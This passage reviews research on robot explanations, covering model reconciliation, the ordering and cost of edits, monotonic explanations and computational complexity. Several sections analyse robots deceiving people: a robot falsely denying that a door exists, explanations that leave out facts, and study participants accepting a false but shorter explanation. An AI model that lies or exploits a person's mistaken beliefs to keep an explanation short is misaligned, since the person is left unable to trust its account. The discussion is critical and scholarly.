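Caglar and colleagues recruited 120 people online for the user study and divided them equally into three groups. The first group received no explanation, the second received an explanation of the robot's choice, and the third received explanations of both the robot's choice and the designer's. In each of six scenarios, the robot recommended a route with advertisements, and participants could accept it or choose another. Their pay was fixed, so time spent on advertisements lowered their hourly earnings. The researchers therefore counted the safe route without advertisements as the correct choice.

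| | No explanation | Robot only | Robot and designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean trust in the robot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Mean trust in the designer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Impassable route chosen (three-route scenarios) | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |

Learning the designer's motive significantly increased participants' trust in him compared with both other groups. Their trust in the robot also rose, but not significantly more than in the robot-only group (p = 0.07). Participants who knew the motive were less likely to act against it. In scenarios with two routes, they avoided the advertisements 18.3% of the time, compared with 55.8% in the robot-only group. With three routes, the figures were 9.2% and 35%. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations.

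Caglar and colleagues call these results counterintuitive. They suspect that the advertisements took too little time to bother anyone, and that some participants tried to help the designer. One participant wrote that by avoiding the advertisements "you might be failing the brief". This is a sensible reading of the task, since the instructions asked only for a route that would get the robot to its destination safely. Participants may have taken the explanation as an instruction, so the low figures don't show that it made them worse at pursuing their own goals.

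The written comments support the original objection better than the choices do. People in the third group often mentioned the designer's wish to show advertisements. In the robot-only group, one participant complained that nobody had explained why the robot preferred the route with advertisements when both routes were the same length. A complete explanation need not include that reason, because completeness allows equally good alternatives.

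## Conciseness: shortening what the listener is told

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations for Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019) measures conciseness by the number of edits in an explanation. This number is a proxy for both the listener's effort in understanding the explanation and the resources the robot uses to send it. It is a better proxy for the robot's resources. A rover on Mars, for example, may have little bandwidth, and each edit uses about the same amount of it, but people find some edits harder to understand than others.

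### What the count leaves out

A fact that appears in every action's definition may be harder to communicate than one that affects a single action, as *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* points out. How well a listener understands an explanation also depends on her mental load and on whether she knows the concepts in it.

Edits differ in importance too. For the Fetch's operator, the one edit about the tucked arm was better preparation than the two about crouching.

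A set of edits also has no order, but the listener hears them one after another. Suppose the operator needs to learn (b), that the robot must be crouched to move, and (c), that tucking makes it crouch. If she hears (b) first, the robot's plan looks impossible until she hears (c). Telling her (c) first avoids this, because the plan then looks wasteful at worst.

### Giving edits different costs

If a designer weights the edits, the complete explanation with the lowest total weight may stop being valid when the listener learns more. In the version of the hospital example with a shared stairwell, telling the commander about either the corridor or the stairwell was enough. If she uses the corridor every day and has never seen the stairwell, a designer might give the corridor edit a lower weight. The planner would then always choose that edit, although only the stairwell edit is monotonic.

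Tang, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Model Reconciliation via Cost-Optimal Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, estimated costs from people's choices. They use programs made up of rules and probabilistic facts instead of planning models. In their example, the agent gives rain and a sprinkler a probability of 0.7 each, and either one implies "wet". The listener knows only about the rain and gives it 0.3. The agent concludes that it is wet, because its most probable wet scenario (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) is more likely than its most probable dry one (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). The listener concludes the opposite, because her figures are 0.3 and 0.7. Raising her probability for rain to 0.7 resolves the disagreement with one edit. Telling her about the sprinkler would take two, a fact and a rule.

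The total cost of an explanation is

cost(E) = c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + c₃n₃ + c₄n₄,

where n₁ to n₄ are the numbers of added facts, changed probabilities, added rules and deleted rules. To set c₁ to c₄, Tang and colleagues recruited 128 people online and kept the data of 100. Participants compared pairs of explanations from a warehouse agent that decides whether to deliver goods, and chose the one that better clarified its reasoning. The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each type of edit a strength β according to how often people prefer it, and defined its cost as e^(−β).

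| Type of edit | Cost |
|---|---|
| Add a fact | 0.87 |
| Change a probability | 0.98 |
| Add a rule | 1.02 |
| Delete a rule | 1.15 |

These costs hardly differ. Under the model, a participant would choose an added fact over a deleted rule about 57% of the time. A longer explanation can have a lower total cost than the shortest one only if the shortest has at least four edits, because even four added facts have a slightly higher total cost than three deleted rules. If the shortest has fewer than four edits, the costs only decide between explanations of equal length.

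The spread in costs is narrow partly because of the formula. Tang and colleagues used the exponential because search algorithms need non-negative costs. Adding 0.2 to each value of −β would also have made the costs positive, but the cost of deleting a rule would then be almost six times that of adding a fact. The study shows which types of edit people prefer, but not how many edits of one type are worth one of another. Participants also judged which explanation was clearer, not which took less effort.

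The difficulty of finding the lowest-cost explanation depended on who accepted the conclusion. If the agent accepts it and the listener doesn't, one good line of support is enough to persuade her. With 1,000 facts and 500 rules, the average cost was still about 1, and an optimized search took less than 0.4 seconds. If the listener accepts the conclusion and the agent doesn't, the explanation has to break every line of support she has for it. At the same size, most exact searches reached the ten-minute limit, and an approximate search found explanations with average costs between 57 and 80. Such explanations contain dozens of edits, however carefully a designer weights them. The definition also doesn't make explanations monotonic, because it requires agreement only at the moment when the listener has accepted the edits.

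### Speaking at the listener's level of detail

Some listeners understand the task correctly but in less detail than the robot. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling* represents such a listener's model as the robot's model with some facts left out. Leaving out these facts removes restrictions on actions, so every plan that works in the robot's model also works in the listener's, along with some that would actually fail. When the listener proposes one of these failing plans as a foil, the robot restores only the facts that show why it fails.

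In the paper's example, a rover returns to its lander before sampling a rock, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. Her model may leave out whether the battery is above 25%, 50% or 75% and whether the rover's store is full. The rover can recharge at the lander, so telling her that sampling needs a charge above 75% is enough to answer her question.

The explanation can also match the listener's expertise. In a demonstration, a Fetch robot put away groceries but needed a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A lay user who asks why gets an explanation about what the robot can reach, while an expert who suggests a particular grasp learns that gripping the jar lower down would cause a collision with the table.

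The experiments show another weakness of counting edits. Restoring one type of fact corrects every statement in which it occurs. On five standard planning domains, restoring one type was always enough to defeat a single foil, but this took an average of 3.6 edits in the Rover domain and 51 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Measured in edits, the Sokoban explanations were about fourteen times as long as the Rover ones, although explanations in both domains introduced only one concept each.

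The paper calls its explanations complete and monotonic, but this is true only for the foils the listener has named. Adding detail can rule plans out but never makes a new one possible, so a foil that has been ruled out stays ruled out. The foil must fail outright, because restoring facts won't rule out one that works but costs more than the robot's plan. The method also assumes that the listener's model is incomplete but contains no errors.

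The robot can explain its decision without identifying exactly which facts the listener lacks. It considers the least detailed models in which her foils would work and finds an explanation that succeeds in all of them, so she may hear something she already knows. Finding the smallest such explanation is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A greedy method repeatedly restores the fact that rules out the most remaining foils relative to its cost. With four foils per problem, the average cost of its explanations was only 1% to 7% above the minimum.

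### Delivering the edits in order

A listener who hears edits one at a time may revise her expectations after each. In an example from *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019), Amy wants to go to the outlet shops. Her friend Monica tells her that the car is ready, then that the rain will stop, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. If Monica had started with the holiday, Amy would have switched to visiting the park immediately, and the news about the car and the rain would only have made the park more attractive.

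A progressive explanation is a complete explanation whose edits come in the order that takes the least total effort. Zhang and Zakershahrak offer four measures of the effort at each step:

- the change in the cost of the listener's best plan
- the square of that change, which penalises big jumps
- the number of changes needed to turn her old best plan into the new one
- the square of that number

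In the example, shopping costs Amy 5, or 1 with the car and good weather, and the park costs 10, or 9 under the same conditions. In Monica's order, the cost of Amy's best plan falls from 5 to 1 and then rises to 9, a total change of 12. If the holiday comes first, the cost rises from 5 to 10 and then falls to 9, a total change of 6.

By the definition of completeness used so far, Monica could have mentioned only the holiday, because knowing about it makes the park Amy's best plan. Zhang and Zakershahrak also require the plan to cost the same in both models, so Amy has to learn that the park costs 9, not 10. Part of the ordering problem therefore comes from this stricter requirement, since an explanation with only one edit needs no ordering.

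The best order for an explanation can depend on the measure used. Suppose the hospital commander already knows that the cellar door is unlocked, so the robot has to mention only the collapsed corridor and the rubble in the cellar. If it starts with the corridor, her best route changes from the corridor to the cellar to the courtyard, and its cost rises from 4 to 5 to 6. If it starts with the rubble, her best route is still the corridor, at a cost of 4, until she hears about the collapse and switches to the courtyard, at a cost of 6. The first order has the smaller sum of squared cost changes (1 + 1 against 0 + 4), but the second changes her plan once instead of twice.

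Zhang and Zakershahrak tested the squared cost measure on two Rover problems, with ten runs each. Progressive explanations were almost as short as the shortest ones, averaging 2.4 edits against 2.3 on the first problem and 2.0 for both on the second. Their total effort was lower on the first problem (83 against 97) but nearly the same on the second (33.5 against 33.9). Finding them took about five times as long as finding the shortest ones.

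The search may also miss the best order, because it needs an estimate of the remaining effort that is never too high. Zhang and Zakershahrak use half the square of the remaining cost gap, which can be too high. For a gap of 3, the estimate is 4.5, but three steps of 1 close the gap with a total effort of 3.

In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) learned the order from people instead. Participants imagined guiding someone out of an earthquake-damaged office and reported one change to the building at a time. A program trained on 66 responses matched 23 of 27 others. In a second setting, a damaged nuclear plant, the learned preferences depended strongly on how much the plan changed between steps and hardly at all on changes in cost. In a test scenario whose steps the researchers plotted, the learned order avoided the swings between plans that the other orders produced.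 This suggests telling the commander about the rubble first, although the researchers suspect that cost mattered little because the plant's cost structure was so simple.

New participants then had to find a way through the plant after hearing about its danger zones in one of three orders.

| Order | Correct plans | Workload score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 | 42 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 52 |
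| By distance from the start | 8 of 12 | 58 |

Zakershahrak and colleagues report a statistically significant difference in workload. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, since the difference between one wrong plan in 27 and seven in 48 could easily be due to chance. They also excluded nearly half of the 163 participants, some for taking more than four minutes, so people who struggled with a particular order may be missing from the results for that order.

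Ordering the edits doesn't weaken completeness or monotonicity, but the explanation isn't complete until the listener has heard every edit that completeness requires. If she is interrupted before then, she may be worse off than if she had heard nothing, like the operator who hears only (b). The planner also has more to search, since ten edits form 1,024 sets but can be put in more than 3.6 million orders.

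### Choosing a plan that is easier to explain

The length of an explanation also depends on the plan. If several plans are optimal for the robot, it can pick the one that needs the fewest edits and lose nothing. Chakraborti and colleagues go further and let the robot accept a worse plan if it is easier to explain. Their algorithm, MEGA, looks for a plan π and an explanation E that minimise

|E| + α · (C(π, R) − opt(R)).

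The plan must work in the robot's model R and be optimal in the edited model H+E. The expression in brackets is how much more π costs than the robot's best plan. The designer chooses α, the number of edits the robot would add to save one unit of plan cost.

The search works as follows:

1. It starts with the unedited mental model and then tries single edits, pairs of edits and so on.
2. In each edited model, it finds the optimal plans, selects the one that costs the robot least and calculates the objective.
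3. It stops at the first model in which one of these plans is also optimal in R. Larger sets can't do better, because they contain more edits and the extra cost is already zero.
4. It returns the plan and explanation with the lowest objective so far.

Since the stopping point doesn't depend on α, one search is enough to compare solutions for every value of α.

To see how α changes the plan, suppose that the hospital's north corridor has collapsed but the cellar is open from end to end. The robot's best route is through the cellar, at a cost of 5, and the courtyard route has a cost of 6. The commander's model differs from the robot's on three points, because the commander believes that the corridor is clear, the cellar door is locked and rubble fills the passage behind it.

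| Edits | Best route in her edited model | Extra cost for the robot | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| any set without the corridor | north corridor | infinite | infinite |
| corridor | courtyard | 1 | 1 + α |
| corridor and door, or corridor and passage | courtyard | 1 | 2 + α |
| all three | cellar | 0 | 3 |

With α = 1, the robot crosses the courtyard and mentions only the corridor, for an objective of 2 rather than the cellar's 3. With α = 3, it takes the cellar and gives all three edits, for an objective of 3 rather than the courtyard's 4. The robot switches routes at α = 2. Even with α = 0, it has to give one edit, because the route the commander expects is impossible.

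Chakraborti and colleagues claim that setting α to the total number of model differences guarantees an optimal plan. It does here, with α = 3, but only because the two routes differ in cost by a whole unit. If the courtyard cost 5.5, its objective at α = 3 would be 2.5, and the robot would still choose it over the cellar.

A robot that accepts a worse plan gives up monotonicity. The explanation for the courtyard is complete, but if the commander later corrects her other two mistakes, she will have the robot's own model, in which the cellar is better, and the explanation will no longer satisfy her. For any plan that isn't optimal in R, correcting all her mistakes would likewise reveal a better one. Giving up monotonicity may be reasonable during a rescue because it saves her attention, but it makes the explanation a poor basis for reviewing the robot's decisions afterwards.

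In a mock search-and-rescue study with 27 participants, the robot's optimal plans had an average cost of 5.5, and explaining them took an average of 2.5 edits to the participant's map. Balanced plans, which trade some plan quality for a shorter explanation, had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one edit. Plans that were already optimal on the participant's map had an average cost of 16 and needed no edits. These averages come from different sets of maps, but on them the balanced plan has the lowest objective (edits plus α times plan cost) when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5.

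As Chakraborti and colleagues had predicted, participants asked for explanations about as often with balanced plans as with the robot's optimal plans, since both looked suboptimal on the participants' maps. But the comparison includes only 12 responses to balanced plans. Participants also asked for explanations about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their map. In an earlier version of the paper, *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017) acknowledge that the objective covers only the robot's costs. It leaves out how hard the explanation is to interpret and how far the plan is from the one the listener would have chosen.

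The search is also slow. Chakraborti and colleagues tested an approximate version that checks only the first optimal plan it finds in each model, so it can miss solutions. It took between 1 and 45 seconds with two model differences, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes with ten.

### Making explanation part of the plan

*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats explaining as an action with its own cost. Its planner tracks the actual state and the listener's beliefs about it. The robot can take an action only if the action works in R and the listener believes that it works. Explanatory actions change her beliefs, and ordinary actions can too. If she sees the robot open a door she thought was locked, the robot doesn't have to tell her that it was unlocked. The planner can also place each explanation before the first action it concerns, so that she isn't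 confused about earlier steps.

In one example, most physical actions cost 10 and going through a door costs 20. The robot's best route costs 80 and needs two explanations. Another route, through a door that the commander believes is locked, costs 100 but needs only one, because she sees the door open. If each explanation costs 1, the totals are 82 and 101, and the robot takes the first route. If each costs 100, the totals are 280 and 200, and the robot takes the second.

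Finding a plan that works in both models has no higher computational complexity than ordinary planning. But such a plan may still look wasteful to the listener, so to make the explanation complete, the planner must also test whether each candidate plan is optimal in her updated model. This method solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, while the approximate version of MEGA solved 22.

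Sreedharan and colleagues also tried replacing the optimality requirement with a penalty for plans that look suboptimal to the listener. The robot then took the route through the door and explained nothing. This avoided the last edit but gave up completeness, since the commander still believed a shorter route was open.

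## Monotonicity: explanations that later facts cannot undo

Completeness describes the listener's model just after she has accepted the edits. She will usually keep learning about the task, from the robot, other people or her own observations. A monotonic explanation remains valid whatever else she learns, as long as what she learns is true in the robot's model. The word has a related meaning in logic, where an inference is monotonic if new premises never cancel its conclusion.

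### A condition on every further set of edits

If there are n model differences and E corrects k of them, the definition covers 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ sets of edits, from E itself up to all of D. Testing the remaining differences one at a time isn't enough. Suppose the hospital's cellar has two doors. Both are unlocked, but the commander thinks they are locked, and she doesn't know about the rubble in the passage behind them. The robot has told her about the collapsed north corridor, so she expects it to cross the courtyard at a cost of 6. If she learns that one door is unlocked, she will still think the other keeps the robot out. The cellar, at a cost of 5, will look better to her than the courtyard only once she learns that both are unlocked.

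The formula that Chakraborti and colleagues printed in 2017, which the 2021 article and the book repeat, doesn't quite guarantee that a monotonic explanation is complete. It covers only models that differ from H in strictly more ways than H+E does, so it excludes H+E itself. Suppose the commander's only mistake is to think that the north corridor is clear. If the robot stays silent, the only larger set of edits is the full correction, after which the plan is optimal. Silence would therefore be monotonic under the formula, even though the commander would still think the plan wasteful. This doesn't affect the definition of an MME, because all three works require an MME to be complete as well as monotonic.

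A complete explanation that isn't monotonic can stop being complete as the listener learns more, then become complete again. It is sure to be complete once her model matches the robot's. So if a true fact undoes an explanation, the robot can always repair it with more true facts. A monotonic explanation never needs this repair, and it stays monotonic when the listener accepts further edits to her model.

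### Obstacles and opportunities

A later fact can undo a complete explanation in two ways. The listener may learn of an obstacle that makes the plan look impossible, as when the Fetch's operator hears that moving requires a crouch, or of an opportunity that makes another plan look better, as when the hospital commander hears that the cellar door is unlocked. In their 2021 article, Sreedharan and colleagues name both outcomes, "suboptimality or inexecutability", when they describe the search for MMEs.

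In both cases the listener has heard only one of two related facts. The plan works in the robot's model, so the robot must have a way past any real obstacle, and the plan looks impossible to her only until she learns what it is. The plan is also optimal in that model, so if an opportunity seems to offer a better plan, something must rule that plan out. The robot's plan looks wasteful to her only until she learns what that is.

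Apart from changes to action costs, every correction to a listener's model either removes possibilities, as a new precondition does, or adds them, as an unlocked door does. It follows that every complete explanation is monotonic for a listener who has the action costs right and either only overestimates or only underestimates what is possible. If she only overestimates, no later correction can reveal a lower-cost plan, and none can rule out the robot's plan, which works under all the restrictions she has yet to learn. If she only underestimates, later corrections can't rule out the robot's plan either, and any new plan they reveal also works in the robot's model, so it can't cost less than the optimal one.

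The problem arises when a listener is too optimistic about some things and too pessimistic about others, as the commander is with her old floor plan.

Correcting a mistaken cost can be enough to undo an explanation. If the commander learns that crossing the courtyard costs more than she thought, another route may look better even though no new route has become possible.

### A plan that looks right for the wrong reason

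An opportunity can cause trouble even when the robot had nothing to explain. Suppose a short corridor of length 2 passes point X and then point Y. The commander thinks the only rubble blocking the corridor is at X, but it is actually at Y. The robot takes a detour of length 5, as she expected.

| Edits | The corridor in her edited model | Her best route | Detour optimal? | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
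| none | blocked at X | detour, 5 | yes | no |
| {X} | clear throughout | corridor, 2 | no | no |
| {Y} | blocked at X and Y | detour, 5 | yes | yes |
| {X, Y} | blocked at Y | detour, 5 | yes | yes |

The minimally complete explanation (MCE) has no edits, because the detour already looks optimal to the commander. If she later discovers that the corridor is open at X, she will wonder why the robot walked past it. Telling her about Y is enough to prevent this, so the minimally monotonic explanation (MME) has one edit.

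That edit would sound pointless at the time, because she already thinks the corridor is closed and the robot would be telling her about a second blockage further along. She also has no reason to ask about a route she expected, so a robot that explains itself only on request would never mention Y. To be monotonic, the robot has to mention Y without being asked.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati note in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* that a decision can match a person's expectations for the wrong reasons. Their example is a robot whose goal differs from the one the person attributes to it, although the same plan happens to be best for both goals. In the corridor case, the person is right about the goal and wrong only about the obstacle.

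In an example from the same paper, a newly noticed opportunity undoes an explanation that a robot has already given. The robot has to photograph a swimming pool in a damaged building and takes a roundabout route through a pump room. Its supervisor, Dave, asks why. The robot tells him about rubble in two places, and he accepts the route. Later that day he notices that a wall beside the pool has collapsed and says the robot could have come in that way. The robot has to add that this area is blocked too.

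The planner could have avoided the second conversation by reporting a different pair of blockages at the start. That pair was also an MCE, but it was monotonic. Monotonicity would not have made the explanation longer, since Dave would have heard two facts either way. The planner would only have had to check which of the shortest explanations later facts could not undo.

### What the guarantee leaves out

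False information can still undo a monotonic explanation. If a colleague wrongly tells the commander that someone has cleared the rubble at Y, and she also learns that X is open, the detour will look wasteful again. The robot couldn't have prevented this by saying more at the start, because even a listener who knows all of D can come to believe something false. Forgetting an edit can also undo the explanation, because the definition covers only what she adds to it.

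The robot's model may also be wrong, for example if its sensors mistake a shadow for rubble. If that has happened at Y, the explanation {Y} is still monotonic according to the robot's model, but a camera image of the clear corridor will overturn it. This is a good outcome because the detour is wasteful. A robot that treated the commander's doubts as another mistake to correct would miss the chance to find a better route.

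Changes in the world cause a similar problem. The wall beside the pool had already collapsed when Dave's robot explained its route, so an MME would have allowed for the gap. If the wall had collapsed an hour after the explanation, the robot's model would have been out of date, and the MME might have failed. Dave couldn't tell from the gap whether the wall had collapsed before or after the explanation.

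The guarantee also covers only the plan that the robot has explained. After hearing about Y, the commander still believes that rubble blocks the corridor at X. If an injured person lies between the two points, the commander will think that nobody can get there from the X end, although the way is open. Chakraborti and Kambhampati raise the general problem that, after a short explanation, people base later decisions on a model that is only partly true. An MPE would avoid this problem, but an MME may not.

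All of this assumes that the robot has estimated her starting beliefs correctly.

### Length against trust

The main argument for monotonicity is that people and robots often work together for a long time. Chakraborti and Kambhampati stress that such relationships are not one-off. Each time a new fact undoes an explanation, the robot has to supply information it could have given earlier. The listener may find it hard to tell whether the robot didn't know this information or chose to withhold it. In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues think it quite possible that people would judge a robot that chose to lie much more harshly than one that made an honest mistake.

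*Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2018) provides some indirect evidence about how people view being caught giving a false explanation. The study asked 147 online participants to imagine a search for victims after an earthquake. In one scenario, a rescuer takes a winding route to avoid rubble in several places, and a teammate asks why. The full answer would list all the rubble. A shorter answer, that a certain door is blocked, would also satisfy the teammate, but it is false.

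Participants leaned towards accepting the false answer. After they read that the teammate would probably find out, that support disappeared when the teammate was human, whether the rescuer was a person or a robot, but remained when the teammate was a robot.

This suggests that people expect discovery to do harm, but it doesn't show how much trust a robot loses when a true but short explanation fails. The answer in the scenario was a lie, and none of the participants had been told it themselves. The second question also came straight after the first and asked whether their decision would change, which may have prompted some to change it.

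Participants also judged a third answer, that the left and right parts of the building have no connection in the upper part of the map. This was true, although the rescuer hadn't reasoned in those terms. When both teammates were human, only 15% objected. Although the paper doesn't discuss this, the answer is also monotonic. It is as short as the lie, but learning about a single door or wall in that area can't undo it, because it already rules out every connection there. If a planning model contains summary facts of this kind, an explanation can be both short and monotonic.

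The main argument against requiring monotonicity is that it can make explanations longer. An MME may include facts that the listener will never need, and in a brief rescue she may learn nothing further that could undo a shorter explanation. How much longer the MME is depends on the task. Chakraborti and colleagues compared MCEs and MMEs on 12 problems from three standard planning domains. On eight problems, the two had the same number of edits. On the other four, all about stacking blocks, the MCEs had two or three edits and the MMEs three to five, out of ten model differences. In the Rover domain, one or two edits were always enough for a monotonic explanation, again out of ten differences. However, the researchers created the mental models by deleting preconditions and effects at random, and people's real mistakes may combine differently.

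The comparison with teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's is meant to show that withholding information is common. The parallel is loose, because a teacher who presents Newton's laws as exact says something she knows is false, whereas every edit must agree with the planner's model. Relativity also leaves what students learned about everyday motion almost unchanged, because the two theories barely differ at low speeds.

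A school also has an advantage over the robot because it largely controls the order in which students learn things, and teachers can prepare them for the revision, whereas the robot can't decide when the commander will look through the doorway at X.

### Omission, lies and selection

In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues mention the objection that minimal explanations are lies by omission because they may rely on the listener's false beliefs to stay short. They set it aside by using "lie" only for information the robot knows to be false.

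Chakraborti and Kambhampati use "lie of omission" for something more serious, which is denying a true part of the robot's model. In the swimming pool example, the robot could falsely tell Dave that there is no door between the engine room and the pool. This would justify the route with one edit instead of two.

Such denials can work only because completeness isn't monotonic. Suppose the commander already knows that the corridor is open at X and asks why the robot took the detour. The robot could truthfully tell her about the rubble at Y, or it could falsely claim that X is blocked, which would restore her original mistake and make the detour look optimal again. If every complete explanation were monotonic, taking away a true belief could never make the detour look optimal to her, because a plan that looked best without that belief would still look best with it.

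Leaving a mistake uncorrected is less serious than denying the truth, but it is easier to do by accident. Chakraborti and Kambhampati point out that someone has to program a robot to lie, whereas a robot that looks for the shortest explanation leaves out information even if nobody intended it to. They defend such omissions by citing Miller's survey and arguing that people also select what to say whenever they explain something.

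The reply shows that leaving things out isn't deceptive in itself, but it doesn't distinguish facts the listener can do without from facts that would change her mind. Neither does minimising the number of edits. In the corridor case, it means telling the commander nothing, which works only while she still believes that X is blocked. Telling her about Y doesn't correct that belief, but the detour now looks optimal with or without it. Similarly, every monotonic explanation may leave many mistakes uncorrected, but it doesn't depend on any of them. The book's charge therefore doesn't apply to an MME, though it may apply to an MCE.

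In medicine, patients can be owed more than this. Chakraborti and Kambhampati trace the tradition of doctors withholding information back to a Hippocratic text that advises concealing most things from the patient. Support for the practice has fallen considerably. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a court held a surgeon liable for failing to warn a patient of a 1–2% chance of paralysis, and she didn't have to prove that the warning would have made her refuse the operation. An MME can leave out a risk like this if knowing about it wouldn't have changed the patient's decision.

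They also doubt that doctors' reasons for withholding information carry over to machines. Patients know that the relationship is unequal and expect to regain their independence when they recover, but people who work with machines generally have no such understanding. Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest obtaining people's consent in advance if a robot might deceive them for the greater good. A designer could treat omissions the same way, by letting the commander choose beforehand whether to hear only what the plan depends on or every mistake on her map.

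## Computability: how hard explanations are to find

Listing every mistake on the commander's map takes time proportional to the size of the two models, but working out which of those mistakes the robot has to correct can take far longer.

### The complexity of a short explanation

In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022), Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati determined how hard explanations are to find in the worst case. The full list of differences is always a complete explanation, so they asked whether there is a complete explanation with k edits. They let every action cost 1, making a lower-cost plan a shorter plan.

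A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. "Is there a plan shorter than this one?" is in NP because a shorter plan proves the "yes". A question belongs to the class coNP if every "no" has such a proof. "Is this plan optimal?" is in coNP because a shorter plan proves the "no".

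The question about explanations combines the two. It asks whether

there is a set E of k edits such that, for every plan π′ shorter than π, π works in H+E and π′ does not.

The class Σ₂ᵖ ("sigma-two-p") consists of questions of the form "is there a u such that, for every v, ...?", where u and v have polynomial length and the rest is quick to check. It is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, in which each further level adds another switch between "there is" and "for every". A planner that guessed the right edits would still have to check them against every shorter plan.

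Sreedharan and colleagues proved that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in this class. Most computer scientists believe that the levels of the hierarchy are all different, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no algorithm can find an MCE in polynomial time in every case.

| Question | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Does any complete explanation exist? | trivial (always yes) |
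| Does π work in a given model? | polynomial time |
| Is π optimal in a given model? | coNP-complete |
| Is there a plan shorter than π? | NP-complete |
| Is there a complete explanation with k edits? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is there any plan at all? | PSPACE-complete |

The results about plans come from Lin, Olz and colleagues (2024), *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification*. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains the polynomial hierarchy. Explaining a plan therefore seems easier than finding out whether one exists. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't quite fair, because the explainer receives the plan as part of its input. A plan can be exponentially longer than the description of its task, and a longer input allows an algorithm more time. A fairer comparison is between explaining a plan π and finding a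 plan shorter than π, and by that standard explaining is harder.

The result also depends on equal action costs. If one step of π cost a million, a better plan might consist of hundreds of thousands of steps that cost 1 each. Such a plan could be too long to serve as v, and the problem might then lie outside Σ₂ᵖ.

Relaxing completeness to a margin δ doesn't help in the worst case, because checking whether a plan is within a given margin of the optimum is also coNP-complete, as Lin and colleagues show. Capping the number of edits does reduce the number of candidates. Twenty model differences allow over a million possible explanations, but only 1,351 of them have at most three edits. If the designer decides that a listener won't take in more than three edits, the number of candidates is no longer the main obstacle, but testing each one for optimality is still hard.

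### Both halves of the proof

To show that the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, Sreedharan and colleagues translate it into a logical formula:

∃X, Z ∀Y: φ₁(X) ∧ ¬φ₂(X, Y) ∧ φ₃(X, Z)

X encodes the choice of edits, and φ₁ allows at most one edit in each of k rounds. φ₃ expresses that π works in the edited model, with Z recording what happens at each step. φ₂ expresses that Y is a plan that reaches the goal in the same model in at most |π| − 1 steps. The planning formulas contain a variable for every fact and action at each time step, and X switches on or off the statements that an edit can change.

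The problem requires exactly k edits, whereas φ₁ also permits fewer. This makes no difference to a planner that searches for an MCE by trying k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, because the answer is first "yes" at the same k in both versions.

The other half of the proof shows that the problem is as hard as any in the class. It takes an arbitrary formula ∃X ∀Y φ in standard form and builds two planning models in which a short explanation exists exactly when the formula is true. The edits represent a choice of values for X, and the shorter plans represent values for Y that would make φ false.

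A formula simpler than the proof allows is enough to show how this works. Let φ be (x ∧ y) ∨ (x ∧ ¬y). It holds for every y if x is true, so ∃x ∀y φ is true. To make φ false, one has to satisfy two conditions, "x is false or y is false" and "x is false or y is true". The listener believes in a shortcut to the goal that consists of these actions:

- One action makes y true.
- Test actions tick off the two conditions if they hold. After the first test, y can no longer change.
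- A final action reaches the goal if both conditions have a tick and the robot holds a permit.

The shortcut takes at most four steps. The robot's plan π instead takes five steps through unrelated actions. In the planner's model, x is true at the start and there are no permits, so the shortcut is closed and π is optimal. The listener believes that x is false and that the robot holds two permits.

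One edit can explain π. If the robot tells her that x is true, one condition requires y to be false and the other requires it to be true, so the shortcut fails and π is optimal. Taking away one permit in her model isn't enough, because she still has the other, and with x false the shortcut works in three steps. The explanation exists because the formula is true. In general, there is one more permit than there are variables in X, and k equals the number of those variables, so the robot can't avoid the logical problem by taking away all the permits.

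The two models in this construction differ only in their initial states, so the robot can face the worst case even when the commander is wrong only about which passages are open, as in the hospital.

### One foil, or every later fact

The complexity paper doesn't address two related questions from earlier sections. The short arguments below do not come from the literature discussed here.

If the listener names a single foil, the question is whether at most k edits make π work and cost less than the foil. A computer can check any proposed set of edits by running both plans in the edited model and comparing their costs. It no longer has to consider every shorter plan, so the question is in NP. This remains true for unequal costs and for a written list of foils. It is not obvious that it holds for a description such as "any route through the cellar", which may cover exponentially many plans.

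The problem is in NP but may still be hard. Sreedharan and colleagues cite a result by Lin and Bercher that finding the fewest changes that make a given plan work is NP-complete in most cases. The result doesn't apply directly, because the changes in that problem don't have to agree with a second model. But it suggests that choosing the fewest edits can be hard even when the planner has no alternatives to rule out.

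Monotonicity looks like a much bigger demand than completeness, since a planner has to consider every set of later corrections and, for each of them, every shorter plan. Written out, the question is whether

there is a set E of at most k edits such that, for every E′ with E ⊆ E′ ⊆ D and every plan π′ shorter than π, π works in H+E′ and π′ does not.

The two occurrences of "every" are adjacent, so we can combine them into "for every pair (E′, π′)". Such a pair still has polynomial length, and checking it takes two simulations, so this question is also in Σ₂ᵖ. By the same reasoning, checking whether a given explanation is monotonic is in coNP, just like checking whether it is complete. The argument gives only an upper bound, so finding an MME might be easier than finding an MCE.

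### Searching from the mental model

To find an MCE, Chakraborti and colleagues search through possible mental models with A*, a standard algorithm that expands the most promising option first. Each node of the search is a model, and each step makes one edit to it:

1. Begin with H in a queue.
2. Take the model with the fewest edits from the queue.
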